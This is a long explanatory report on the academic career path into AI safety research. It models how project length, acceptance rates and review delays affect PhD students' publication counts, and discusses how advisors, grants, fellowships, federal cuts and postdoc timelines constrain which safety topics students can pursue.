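Safety teams do not ignore credentials entirely. Anthropic says in *Shape how AI meets the world* that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and some never went to college. Half is a high proportion because PhDs are uncommon among software engineers. The figure covers all technical staff, so the proportion on safety teams could be higher or lower.

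Individual careers show a similar mixture, though two examples are too few to establish a rate. Trenton Bricken, who works on Anthropic's alignment team, has a Harvard PhD in systems biology, according to MATS's *Trenton Bricken*. Shah spent six years on his PhD and joined a safety research group in his fourth year, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. Both have PhDs, which their teams now treat as optional, but neither began his in AI safety.

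At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, more than 60% of participants named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment research. They may have overestimated what employers wanted, or employers may have relaxed their requirements since then.

The labs have mostly stopped formally requiring a PhD, but a good PhD is still strong evidence of the skills they ask for. How much it helps is unknown because the labs have not published records of rejected applicants.

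### Two students and three employers

Ana and Ben are hypothetical students finishing machine learning PhDs. They are equally good engineers, and each has done one internship. Ana has four first-author papers at top ML conferences, all about recognising objects in video, and a strong letter from an advisor whom few safety researchers know. Ben has one first-author paper, on the fine-tuning problem, which he wrote with a mentor whom safety teams know and trust.

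A university would almost certainly prefer Ana. The typical AI candidate who gives a job talk has about five first-author papers, and Ana is much closer to that number than Ben. Ana may still need a postdoc first. Ben's mentor would help him only if the hiring committee respected the mentor's judgement.

Ana's advantage is smaller at a general industry lab, but she still has one. She meets the rough benchmark of three first-author papers and an internship. Ben does not, though he is not formally excluded. For one general research job, Google DeepMind accepts "high-quality projects" in place of publications and prefers but does not require a PhD. For a model-training job, Anthropic asks for a master's or PhD, which both students have. Ben's language-model topic also counts in his favour, and his mentor may be able to refer him.

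The outcome at a safety team is harder to predict, but the MATS formula gives a rough idea of how relevance might offset Ana's longer record. Suppose reviewers give Ana 9 for research skills and Ben 7, and give both 7 for everything else.

| Applicant | Relevance of research | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Distant (0.60) | 6.2 |
| Ana, if her papers were closer to the team's work | Adjacent (0.85) | 7.3 |
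| Ben | Direct (1.0) | 7.0 |

With these invented marks, Ben scores higher than Ana, but she would score higher if her four papers were on an adjacent topic, such as making image models robust to attack. The formula also leaves out references, which are Ben's main advantage. A team with nobody free to supervise a newcomer might choose him because his mentor can say that he works well alone, though a lukewarm reference from that mentor could lead the team to reject him. Ana would do better at a team like OpenAI's agent safety group, which does not ask for previous safety experience.

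Ana could probably fix her weakness faster than Ben could fix his. She needs to work closely with a safety researcher whose opinion other teams trust, which a training programme could arrange in about three months. Getting a place would be difficult, since MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants. Ben needs two more first-author papers to reach the industry benchmark, which would take him nearly two years at 10 to 12 months each.

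## How the thesis calendar penalises slow problems

The rough benchmark for interviews at top industry labs is three first-author papers, which take much longer to produce on some problems than on others. A student who picks long projects can attempt fewer before the degree ends, and any of them may fail.

### Counting projects

Suppose a student has four years of research time, runs one project at a time and wants three first-author acceptances at the top ML conferences. Each project produces a paper, which the student may submit up to three times, with a 30% chance of acceptance each time. All three submissions fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so a project succeeds with probability *q* = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 0.66.

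The number of projects, *N*, is the research time divided by the length of a project, rounded down. The chance that exactly *k* of them succeed is

P(*k*) = *N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *k*)

and adding this up from *k* = 3 to *k* = *N* gives the chance of at least three acceptances.

| Length of each project | Projects in four years | Average number accepted | Chance of at least three |
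| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 8 | 5.3 | 98% |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.6 | 58% |
| 16 months | 3 | 2.0 | 28% |
| 18 months | 2 | 1.3 | 0% |

A student whose projects take six months each is almost certain to reach the target number of accepted papers. If each project takes a year, the odds are only slightly better than even. At eighteen months, the student can't reach the target even if every paper is accepted.

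The result depends only on how many projects fit in the time available. Someone with six years of research time and eighteen-month projects could finish four, and would have the same 58% chance as the student with four one-year projects. Someone with three years, as on a short UK doctorate, would have an 89% chance with six-month projects and a 28% chance with one-year projects.

The model assumes that every project yields something to submit, that reviewers are equally likely to accept every paper, that a rejection has no bearing on the next decision, and that reviews take no time. It also leaves out any improvement in the student's skill.

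### How realistic is 30%?

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) reports that ICLR accepted between 26% and 33% of submissions every year from 2018 to 2025. In 2017, with only 489 submissions, ICLR accepted 40.5%. The latest conference rates are at the low end of that range or below it. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 27.4% of 19,525 submissions, and ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6%. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives a rate of 24.5% for the NeurIPS main track. At a 25% acceptance rate, the student's chance of three papers falls to 94% with six-month projects and 44% with one-year projects.

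A student with an established advisor probably does better than these averages. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. Even when these papers reached full review, ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

The assumption about resubmission is weaker. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, 51% of papers rejected once would be accepted on one of the next two tries. Huang followed 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected and found that 71.2% never reappeared as a public preprint or in any indexed venue. Only 280 later got into ICLR. Matching by title may miss renamed papers, and some authors presumably gave up early, but 66% still looks too high for an average project.

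Luck does matter, though. Huang cites an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 25.9% of them. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers by lottery would disagree on 37.5%, so reviewing is more consistent than a lottery, but a good paper can easily be rejected once. Short projects keep their advantage even at the opposite extreme to the model, where a rejected paper never gets in anywhere. The chance of three acceptances would then be 45% with six-month projects and 8% with one-year projects.

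### Waiting, better papers and outstanding papers

Resubmitting a rejected paper takes months. Papers for ICLR 2027 were due on 25 September 2026, according to ICLR. The next deadline at a top ML conference is ICML's on 22 January 2027, 17 weeks later, according to Huang, Mairal and colleagues in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. If each round takes four months, a paper that gets in on its third attempt is accepted a year after it was first submitted. In a four-year degree, only projects finished by the end of the third year get all three attempts, and a project finished on the last day gets none. Students who do six-month projects lose little because most of their projects finish early enough. A student who does one-year projects effectively has only three that can be published before the degree ends, so all three must be accepted for the student to get three papers.

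| Assumption changed | Eight six-month projects | Four one-year projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 58% |
| Each submission has a 25% chance | 94% | 44% |
| Resubmission never works | 45% | 8% |
| Each decision takes four months and must arrive before the degree ends | 92% | 28% |
| One-year papers have a 45% chance per submission | 98% | 87% |
| One-year papers have a 60% chance per submission | 98% | 98% |

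Revising a rejected paper also takes work. If each resubmission takes the student a month, the student still has time for at least six short projects and at least an 89% chance. The one-year projects no longer all fit, and the chance with them falls to 28% even if reviews are instant.

The last two rows show what happens if a slow project produces a better paper. Because there would be half as many one-year papers, each would need a 60% chance of acceptance at every submission, twice that of a six-month paper, to make up the difference. Nobody seems to have measured how acceptance varies with the time spent on a project. A year of extra work could fix the weaknesses that reviewers complain about, but reviewers do not seem to give higher scores to papers that later change the direction of research. Huang measured this change by how far the work that built on a paper departed from the work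 the paper drew on, and found almost no correlation with review scores.

The gap between review scores and later influence varied by subject. Papers on text-to-video generation ranked about 27 percentile points higher on review scores than on this measure of influence, while papers on safe reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error without letting them do damage) ranked about 9 points lower. Safe reinforcement learning is one small area of safety, and the measure counts only citations between ICLR submissions, but the result is still a reason to doubt that reviewers will reward a slow safety paper for its long-term importance.

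A slow project could also be worthwhile if one outstanding paper counted as much as three ordinary ones. With two eighteen-month projects, the student would have an 88% chance of reaching the target if every accepted paper were outstanding, 55% if half were, and 13% if one in ten were. Choosing slow projects is therefore sensible only for someone with good reason to expect an outstanding paper, and even that person has to convince an employer that the paper is outstanding before the citations arrive.

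Fierce competition can make a risky project more attractive. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models how research groups form, produce work and dissolve. In the model, selection favours high-risk, high-reward science, especially where competition is fierce, because the few gambles that succeed do so spectacularly. The paper adds that successful risk-takers may not be able to pass their success on to their students, because it was partly luck. In the paper-count model, the target is low and fixed, so the steady student does better. If a job required a record that steady work could not produce, the risky project would be the better choice.

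### What universities require

Degree rules are usually less demanding than the job market. Florida State University's computer science department requires a thesis defence and one accepted first-author paper in a venue ranked B or higher by the Computing Research and Education Association. *Minimum Satisfactory Progress of a PhD Student in the FSU CS Department* also allows a first-author paper to replace the preliminary exam or the later exam on the thesis plan. A student with two eighteen-month projects has an 88% chance of getting one paper into a top ML conference, or better if less selective venues count. That leaves up to a 12% risk of finishing four years of research without meeting the requirement.

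Finnish universities are more flexible. The University of Helsinki's *Structure and criteria of doctoral theses* gives two or three articles as typical for an article-based thesis. One may be enough if it is particularly good, and manuscripts that are ready to submit can count. Under Helsinki's life sciences criteria, faculties should consider the target duration of the degree when they set the number. Aalto University's *Aalto Doctoral Programme in Science* also allows articles not yet accepted for publication. A student at either university could graduate with a slow project still under review, although an employer might give it little credit.

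Progress reviews create earlier deadlines. Carnegie Mellon's computer science school formally reviews its PhD students every semester. Students used to call this "Black Friday", and the mystery around it led to anxiety, according to the SCS PhD Advisory Committee's *Welcome to SCS*. In one of the university's programmes, the whole faculty discusses each student twice a year, under the *Policy on monitoring of student progress and termination of advising relationship*. The advisor first sends a written evaluation of the student's accomplishments and shortcomings and recommends a satisfactory or unsatisfactory rating.

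If decisions on papers take four months, a student working on six-month projects has an 8% chance of having no acceptance after two years of research. The chance rises to 34% with one-year projects and 70% with eighteen-month projects. An advisor who understands the work can explain that an empty publication list is normal for the problem. A student with no publications depends on that explanation much more than a colleague with two papers does.

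### The three safety problems

The fine-tuning problem fits the calendar well. Six months per project is realistic, including time for writing, and a negative result can still be informative. The main risk is that another group publishes the same experiment first. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, lists losing months of work this way as one of the degree's frustrations.

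The shutdown problem fits the model badly because the model assumes that every project yields a paper. If half of the student's attempts at a definition leave nothing to submit, a one-year project succeeds with probability 0.33 instead of 0.66, and the chance of at least three papers from four projects is 11%. The student would still have an 80% chance of at least one paper, so the lower success rate hurts their job prospects much more than their chance of graduating.

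The shutdown problem need not take up the whole PhD. Suppose the student spends thirty months on five quick projects and eighteen months on the shutdown problem, which yields no paper. If the quick projects come first, the chance of three acceptances by the end of the degree is 78%, even if each decision takes four months. If the student does the same work but starts with the shutdown problem, the chance is 42%, because the last quick papers run out of time for resubmission. Even a student who does the quick projects first may find it hard to start on the shutdown problem without worrying about publications, since there is only a 42% chance that all three acceptances have arrived by month thirty.

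How long the monitoring problem takes depends on which models the student can access. An experiment on a small open model can take about as long as a fine-tuning project, with similar odds of success. If a student waits six months for a company to grant access to a frontier model, a six-month experiment becomes a one-year project, unless the student has other work to do while waiting. Many students will never get that access. For them, the calendar matters less than whether to use an open model or choose a different problem.

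### The case for short projects

Much useful safety work is quick, and the thesis calendar does not penalise students who choose it. A comment under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* lists interpretability, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, benchmarks and theory as areas where a lack of computing power matters less. Theory can be slow, but the others often suit experiments of a few months. Slow problems also have quick parts. A student interested in shutdown could publish a counterexample to an existing definition, or test whether current models resist being turned off in a simple simulated task, before seeking a better definition.

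Short projects may also be better training. The essay calls tight feedback loops the most important factor for learning and says PhD students often wait months or years to find out whether a project worked. In the model, the first decision comes after ten months for a six-month project, sixteen for a one-year project and twenty-two for an eighteen-month project. A student on short projects also practises choosing a question and writing up the answer eight times instead of twice. Someone who plans to work on the shutdown problem later may do it better after that practice.

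Evidence on this from the life sciences is mixed. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama surveyed 270 mid-career researchers about how they had spent their time as PhD students and postdocs, then traced their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. Researchers who had spent a moderate amount of time on their first topic later produced more novel work than those who had spent very little or very long on it. Spending more time finding and formulating the question was also associated with more novel work, while spending more time producing results was associated with less. These patterns lasted for over ten years after the researchers changed topics.

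Spending the whole PhD on one problem looks unwise, but so does rushing the choice of question to meet the next deadline. Most of the work on the shutdown problem is formulating the question, and a strict paper schedule leaves the least time for that stage. The study linking longer preparation to more novel work cannot show that the preparation caused the novelty, since more original people may spend longer choosing what to work on.

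### Does time pressure make students more cautious?

No study seems to have measured whether deadlines or degree length change how much risk machine learning students take. The model describes the incentives, but students may not follow them. The closest evidence comes from other fields and mostly from people later in their careers.

A supervisor writing in University Affairs (*Scientists can't take risks until they are in their 40s*) took 5.5 years over a PhD and had time to fail without putting the degree at risk. The supervisor's students have three to four years, and their top priority is now "a safe, publishable story". In the interview study *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), one astronomer reports always running a risky project alongside a safe one, and a master's student chose the riskier project because it was more exciting. The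 study concludes that early-career researchers without tenure have to be especially careful, because a failed risk can harm their careers. Running two projects at once would weaken the paper-count model's result, though each project would take longer.

*Risk in science* (Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, 2026) used a survey and publication records to measure risk-taking among life-science PhD students in Sweden. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25% of the variation between students. This association was stronger where supervisors met students more often, and it persisted for ten years, even after students had moved on and changed topics. Funding conditions also mattered. The findings suggest that two students with the same deadline may react very differently depending on their supervisor, though the study does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

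The only randomised evidence concerns professors. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and randomly varied the grant's size and length. Longer grants made both tenured and untenured professors less concerned with speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

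If students respond like untenured professors, an extra year of funding would let them work more slowly but would not make them much bolder, because they would still need papers for the next job. However, this evidence comes from professors answering questions about hypothetical grants, and an extra year is a much larger change for a student with four years of research time than a 15% extension is for a professor.

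## How advisors and research grants constrain a student's topic

A student with enough time for a slow problem still needs a professor to supervise it and someone to fund it. In computing, the professor often does both, and has often promised a funder that the lab will work on a particular topic. Some students can change topics easily, but others face topic lock-in, meaning they would lose their pay, their supervision or much of their progress towards the degree if they switched.

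### What an advisor controls

An advisor has a say in a student's admission, pay, authorship and graduation, and later writes their most important reference letter. A student who falls out with their advisor loses a supervisor, a co-author and their main referee at once, and often their pay too, whereas an employee who falls out with a manager can look for another job and name someone else as a referee.

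Professors also have more applicants to choose from than they did a few years ago. In the departments that CRA can track, PhD applications from international students rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. A professor with doubts about a safety-minded student can easily find another good applicant.

Advisors seldom need to use this power openly. *Research independence* (2024), a study of how far French PhD students' topics differ from their supervisors', reports that students often let their supervisor choose their first project. Later, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a student is unlikely to pursue even a good idea if the supervisor hates it.

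On most projects, an advisor and a student want the same thing. Gleave and colleagues call the advisor's incentives "reasonably aligned" with the student's, since both gain when the student's papers do well. They also think a good advisor's judgement is a large part of what a PhD offers. Testing an idea can take six months, so a student working alone could test eight in four years. An experienced researcher may see immediately that an idea won't work, and a student can ask an advisor about a new one every week.

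This works only if the advisor understands the problem. Someone who studies language models can probably give good advice on the fine-tuning problem. An advisor who is new to the shutdown problem can check a proof, but may not be able to tell whether the definition behind it is worth proving anything about. Gleave suggests asking safety researchers whether an idea would matter for safety, and other machine learning researchers whether it is feasible and interesting. Their advice helps, but these researchers don't decide when the student graduates.

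The student's and advisor's interests can also diverge when a topic doesn't suit the lab. A lab known for computer vision attracts students and grants because of that reputation, and a paper on AI shutdown adds little to it. The advisor would also have to learn a new literature to supervise the work properly, which is a lot to ask of a professor without tenure. Some advisors, though, want to move into a new area and are glad to have a student explore it first.

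*Research independence* gives some idea of what happens to students whose research differs from their supervisor's. It covers 42,630 people who finished science and engineering PhDs in France between 2004 and 2013. It used a neural network to compare each thesis abstract with the abstracts of papers the supervisor published during that PhD, and counted students as more independent the less similar the abstracts were.

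Independent students tended to have supervisors who had less research impact, had fewer collaborators, and did not publish with them. These students were more likely than others to start an academic career. Those who did so published more papers, but received fewer citations and were less likely to get a post outside France.

The text comparison can't show whether each of these students chose independence or was neglected by a supervisor. The results also vary by subject. Among people who stayed in academia, independence was associated with better careers in mathematics and physics, but with worse ones in engineering and in the group that combines medicine, biology and chemistry. If machine learning follows the same pattern, working independently would harm a student's career less on the mathematical shutdown problem than on an experimental one, but the results don't show computing separately.

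### The standing of safety in machine learning departments

Academics think much better of safety research than they used to. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard and incoming professor at Boston University, compares the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says plenty of students in academia want to work on it.

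Saphra works on interpretability, which mainstream machine learning already rewards, so she may be seeing the most popular part of safety research. A proposal on the shutdown problem could still puzzle many of the same professors.

Student interest has probably grown faster than the supply of advisors who can supervise safety work. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years, whereas it takes about a decade to train a professor. Interviews conducted by MATS also suggested a shortage of supervisors across the field.

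Some professors have responded by moving towards safety. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that demand for advisors led some academics who study language to take up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. They summarise the attraction as: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." An applicant interested in mechanistic interpretability may therefore find an advisor more easily than one interested mainly in monitoring or shutdown.

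Gleave advises applicants to find out how good a professor is at research and mentoring, how interested they are in safety, and how freely their students choose projects. The professor's current students are the best people to ask. In a discussion under his essay, Gleave says he has seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become fine researchers because they also learned from other students, postdocs and reviewers, though he admits that selective admissions may explain part of this. His observation still suggests that a student could do well with a strong advisor who merely tolerates safety work, as long as someone else can supply the safety expertise.

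### How a grant fixes a student's topic

A professor who wants to hire a research assistant usually begins by writing a proposal that describes a question, the methods and a budget, which might include pay for two students over three years. Reviewers take months to judge it. If the proposal succeeds, the professor hires the students and reports to the funder on progress, typically once a year and again at the end. The students' papers go into those reports and later support the professor's next application. A student may therefore spend their third year on a question that the advisor proposed before the student applied to the PhD program.

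A professor's freedom to choose a topic depends on the kind of grant. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) distinguishes between open calls, where researchers propose their own questions, and targeted calls, where the funder chooses the subject and sometimes the method.

Grants also affect how fast an advisor wants results. Myers and Tham found in a survey that professors with longer or larger grants would worry less about speed. They take this as a sign that much of the racing in science is done to get resources. An advisor whose grant is about to run out has a good reason to prefer a paper this year to a better one in two years.

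Working on the advisor's project has advantages. The AAU, an association of research universities, points out that an assistantship ensures the advisor takes a close interest in the student's research and pays for the supplies and equipment, which in machine learning often means computing power. A student with complete freedom but no computing budget would struggle with the monitoring problem.

Surveys of how students are paid give quite different figures, depending on what they count. NCSES asks new PhDs for their main source of support over the whole degree. CRA's *Graduate Support* counts the students that North American departments supported in a single year.

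| Type of support | Main source over the degree, 2024 graduates (NCSES) | Students supported in 2025 (CRA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistantship | 57.7% | 51.5% |
| Teaching assistantship | 15.9% | 41.3% |
| PhD fellowship | 14.9% | 6.5% |

The CRA column includes only fellowships that fully support a student, and the NCSES figure for assistantships includes traineeships. The largest difference is in teaching. Many students probably teach for a year or two, perhaps at the start or between grants, and get most of their support from other sources.

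US departments paid 40% of their research assistants from the university's own money in 2025. Their advisors may still decide the topic, but are less likely to have promised it to anyone else. Counting all types of support, external money paid for about 6,200 of the 18,700 students in CRA's survey, or one in three.

Students' dependence on grants also varies by type of university and by department. External funds paid for 65% of research assistants at public universities and 47% at private ones. NCSES found that 63.1% of new PhDs in mathematics and statistics had supported themselves mainly by teaching, and only 15.8% mainly through research assistantships or traineeships. A student who wants to work on the shutdown problem, which needs little equipment, might therefore have more freedom in a mathematics department, if someone there is willing to supervise the work.

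### What it costs to change subject

A student can change topic most easily by staying within the advisor's grant. If the grant is for making language models robust against hostile users, the fine-tuning problem fits with little adjustment, and the funder may welcome the work. The monitoring problem could fit a grant on explaining what models do. Few grants in mainstream machine learning would cover a new definition of shutdown behaviour, and a professor who wants to change a project's aims substantially may need the funder's permission.

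A student can also work on safety alongside the funded project. This takes longer, but the student keeps the pay and the advisor.

Moving from a research assistantship to a teaching assistantship usually reduces a student's pay only slightly. In US computer science departments, the median nine-month stipend for 2025–26 was about $27,400 for research assistants and $26,500 for teaching assistants. The main drawback is that teaching leaves less time for research.

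If the advisor doesn't accept the new topic, the student has to find another advisor with funding and some interest in the subject. The student may spend months looking and more months learning a new area, and the first advisor may write a less enthusiastic recommendation letter. Students on visas have fewer ways to get through a gap in funding, because US student visas restrict outside work.

In the paper-count model, losing one of four research years halves the chance of three accepted papers for a student with one-year projects, but lowers it only slightly for a student with six-month projects. Changing topic therefore does the most harm to students who want to move to slower projects. It does less harm early in the degree, when a student has fewer unfinished papers to abandon.

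Mancuso and Broström mention a concern from Broström's earlier work that students who depend entirely on a supervisor's grants may get locked into overly well-defined projects. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that being hired for a specific project "cancels out" the freedom that makes a PhD attractive, though its author is less sure that this applies outside Germany.

### Students with their own money

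If grants lock students in, those with fellowships should choose different topics from those on assistantships. The research on fellowships mostly measures other things.

Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, studied 3,678 people who applied for the NSF's graduate fellowship between 1995 and 2005. Some won it, and the others received an "honourable mention", which carries no money. The study assumes that these runners-up relied on assistantships instead. It matched winners with runners-up on field, earlier publications, type of university and gender. The applicants came from engineering, the life sciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and the social sciences.

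Winning the NSF award raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and of going on to a postdoc by 5.7 points. It made no clear difference to the chance of going straight into a tenure-track job. Winners also published more and received more citations. Unmeasured differences in ability could explain part of this, since the NSF's reviewers presumably had reasons for ranking the winners higher.

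Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that fellowship winners were more likely than runners-up to write papers with their advisors. They had wondered whether independent money would separate the two. A fellowship may therefore improve a student's bargaining position without taking them far from the advisor's subject. Alternatively, these students may have changed subject and brought their advisors along. One advisor surveyed for the study said that a student's fellowship had been a chance to take the lab in a new direction.

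Some winners reported more freedom. One said the fellowship was "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions", and another said it had allowed higher-risk work. A third winner had the money but felt isolated in a department that didn't support the proposal. These were answers to an open-ended question, so they can't show how common each experience was.

*Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students* (2025) reports interviews with 23 US engineering students. Participants described having more flexibility over their projects and choice of advisor with fellowship funding. All had held fellowships, so the interviews offer no comparison with students who had only been assistants.

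Greater freedom may have a drawback for students' research careers. In the biomedical sciences, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, found that more fellowships and traineeships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, led departments to enrol more students, especially women. According to Graddy-Reed and colleagues, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari also found that students on assistantships were more likely to go into research careers, perhaps because they worked more closely with a professor.

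These studies are weak evidence on topic lock-in in machine learning because the two larger ones mostly cover other fields and measure careers and publications instead of topics. A direct test would compare the text of theses with that of supervisors' papers, as *Research independence* does, and combine the results with records of how each student was paid.

### How much money it takes to move a professor

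If a student's advisor has no interest in safety, evidence from medicine suggests that a safety grant would have to be large to change the advisor's mind.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how similar scientists' earlier work was to the subjects of NIH's targeted calls, then examined who applied and how much money was on offer. Scientists responded to money, but similarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

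In an earlier version of the study, getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This implies starting funding of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is a small change. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives the example of moving from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same research animal and approach. The published abstract omits the dollar figure and states only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

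At $1 million a year each, $205 million would get about 41 professors to shift their research topics slightly for five years. That is about 2% of the 1,717 full-time-equivalent machine learning professors Luo counted. The real price in machine learning is probably much lower, because a professor who changes subject can often keep the same hardware and software, while a biologist may need new animals, equipment and approvals. But even a much lower price would be well above the cost of one student.

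Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. These grants seem to work largely by attracting people whose work is already close to the subject.

Mancuso and Broström tested whether winning such a grant changes what researchers publish. They used 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, and measured how closely each researcher's papers matched the text of the call before and after it. They then looked for two effects:

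application effect = (change among applicants) − (change among similar researchers who didn't apply)

funding effect = (change among winners) − (change among rejected applicants)

Researchers who applied for funding moved towards the subject of the call. Winning the funding produced no statistically significant further shift, which was especially striking among men and junior researchers.

Perhaps rejected applicants keep the ideas and collaborators they gained while writing the application, and find the money elsewhere. Winners may also use the language of the call to describe work they already planned to do. The results suggest that a professor's subject depends less on winning a particular grant than the contract might imply. They don't show that the students on those grants had the same freedom, since an advisor can keep several projects going while the student works on the one the grant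 pays for.

A professor's shift toward a grant's topic may not last. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners of NIH's targeted grants at first published articles close to the subject of the call, but became less focused on it within a few years. A safety-minded applicant should probably look at what a professor worked on before receiving a safety grant.

### The federal cuts

In 2025 the US government cancelled more than a thousand NSF grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. A research assistant whose advisor loses a grant needs another source of pay quickly, whatever stage the thesis has reached.

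Computing depends less on federal money than many sciences do. In 2024, 6.2% of full-time graduate students in computing relied mainly on federal support, compared with 24.0% in biology, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*. The computing figure includes master's students, most of whom probably pay their own way, so the share among PhD students must be higher. That share is unlikely to exceed the one in three who had external support of any kind, because some of that support came from companies and foundations.

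Teaching assistantships, the usual fallback, may also be shrinking. US departments pay for 99% of their teaching assistants from university funds. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* warns that falling master's enrolment will reduce departments' revenue, especially where international students make up more than half of new admissions. A department with less fee income and fewer undergraduates to teach will find it harder to support a student whose grant has ended.

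CRA also expects a decline in doctoral admissions to produce fewer PhDs in the early 2030s. The federal cuts can't explain all of this decline, because new computer science PhD enrolments in the departments CRA tracks had already peaked in 2021. With fewer places and more applicants, professors can be choosier, and students have less power to negotiate over topics.

The cuts may do little direct harm to safety research, since federal agencies have only limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer. Safety-adjacent topics such as robustness probably have more funding to lose. The cuts could also make private safety grants more attractive, because a professor with few other options may be willing to change topics for less money than the scientists in Myers's study were.

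### Does a safety grant also lock students in?

Several funders outside the usual academic system support safety research at universities. They include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the largest. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "navigating transformative AI". That total includes grants to non-profits and individuals, so university labs received only part of it.

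When one of these funders gives a grant to a professor, the student is in much the same position as on a federal grant. The subject is closer to what the student cares about, but safety is a broad field. A student who thinks monitoring is the most urgent problem may spend three years on interpretability because that is what the grant covers.

Critics think funders have already concentrated too much effort in a few areas. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. A student whose grant dates from the height of the enthusiasm may graduate to find that employers want something else, though this could happen with any fashionable topic in machine learning.

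The small number of funders further limits which topics a student can pursue. The publication Transformer describes much of the money for training safety researchers as coming from a small, close-knit group of donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. If those donors share a view about which problems matter, a professor with an unusual idea may have nowhere else to apply. However, specialist funders may also support problems that ordinary reviewers would not consider worthwhile, and the shutdown problem is a likely example.

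The wording of a safety grant partly determines how much it constrains a student's topic. An award for progress on keeping AI systems under human control would let a student try several approaches and drop the ones that fail, while an award that specifies a method and a list of experiments would not. IFP's *Improving graduate student mentorship by investing in traineeship grants* proposes that the government fund more training grants, which support students through a department or programme so that they depend less on a single professor's project. Safety funders could also offer training grants.

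Students should also ask how long the funding lasts. A three-year safety grant, like a three-year fellowship, ends well before a typical US PhD does. If the advisor's next grant is for computer vision, the student may have to support themselves by teaching while they finish the safety work, or drop it.

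## Postdocs and professors before tenure

Researchers who stay in academia after the PhD face two more deadlines. A postdoc has one to three years to become a credible candidate for a professorship. A new assistant professor then has about six years to win grants, recruit students, publish, and become known to researchers elsewhere who can vouch for their work.

### The postdoc years

Postdocs were once unusual in computing. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% of new assistant professors in 2018 had done one, and 38% came straight from a PhD. By 2025 the proportions had roughly reversed, according to the Computing Research Association. Amato and colleagues attribute the change partly to tight budgets, which left fewer faculty posts, and to programmes that paid for postdocs in the meantime.

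Faculty posts have become scarcer. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 advertised tenure-track posts at 423 institutions for 2024. *Computer Science Jobs in Academia*, an article on a jobs site, reports 588 posts at 311 institutions for 2026, about a third fewer. Of these, 29%, or around 170, were in AI and machine learning.

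A postdoc has less time to publish than the contract suggests, because universities recruit most of a year ahead. Applications for the University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* posts starting in fall 2026 were due by 15 December 2025. On that schedule, someone who starts a two-year postdoc in September has about 15 months before they must apply for a professorship that directly follows it.

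The table below applies the paper-count model to this calendar, assuming a 30% chance of acceptance per submission and four months per decision. It includes only papers begun during the postdoc and accepted before the application.

| Length of postdoc | Time before applying | Average acceptances, six-month projects | Average acceptances, one-year projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
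| 2 years | 15 months | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 years | 27 months | 1.8 | 0.7 |

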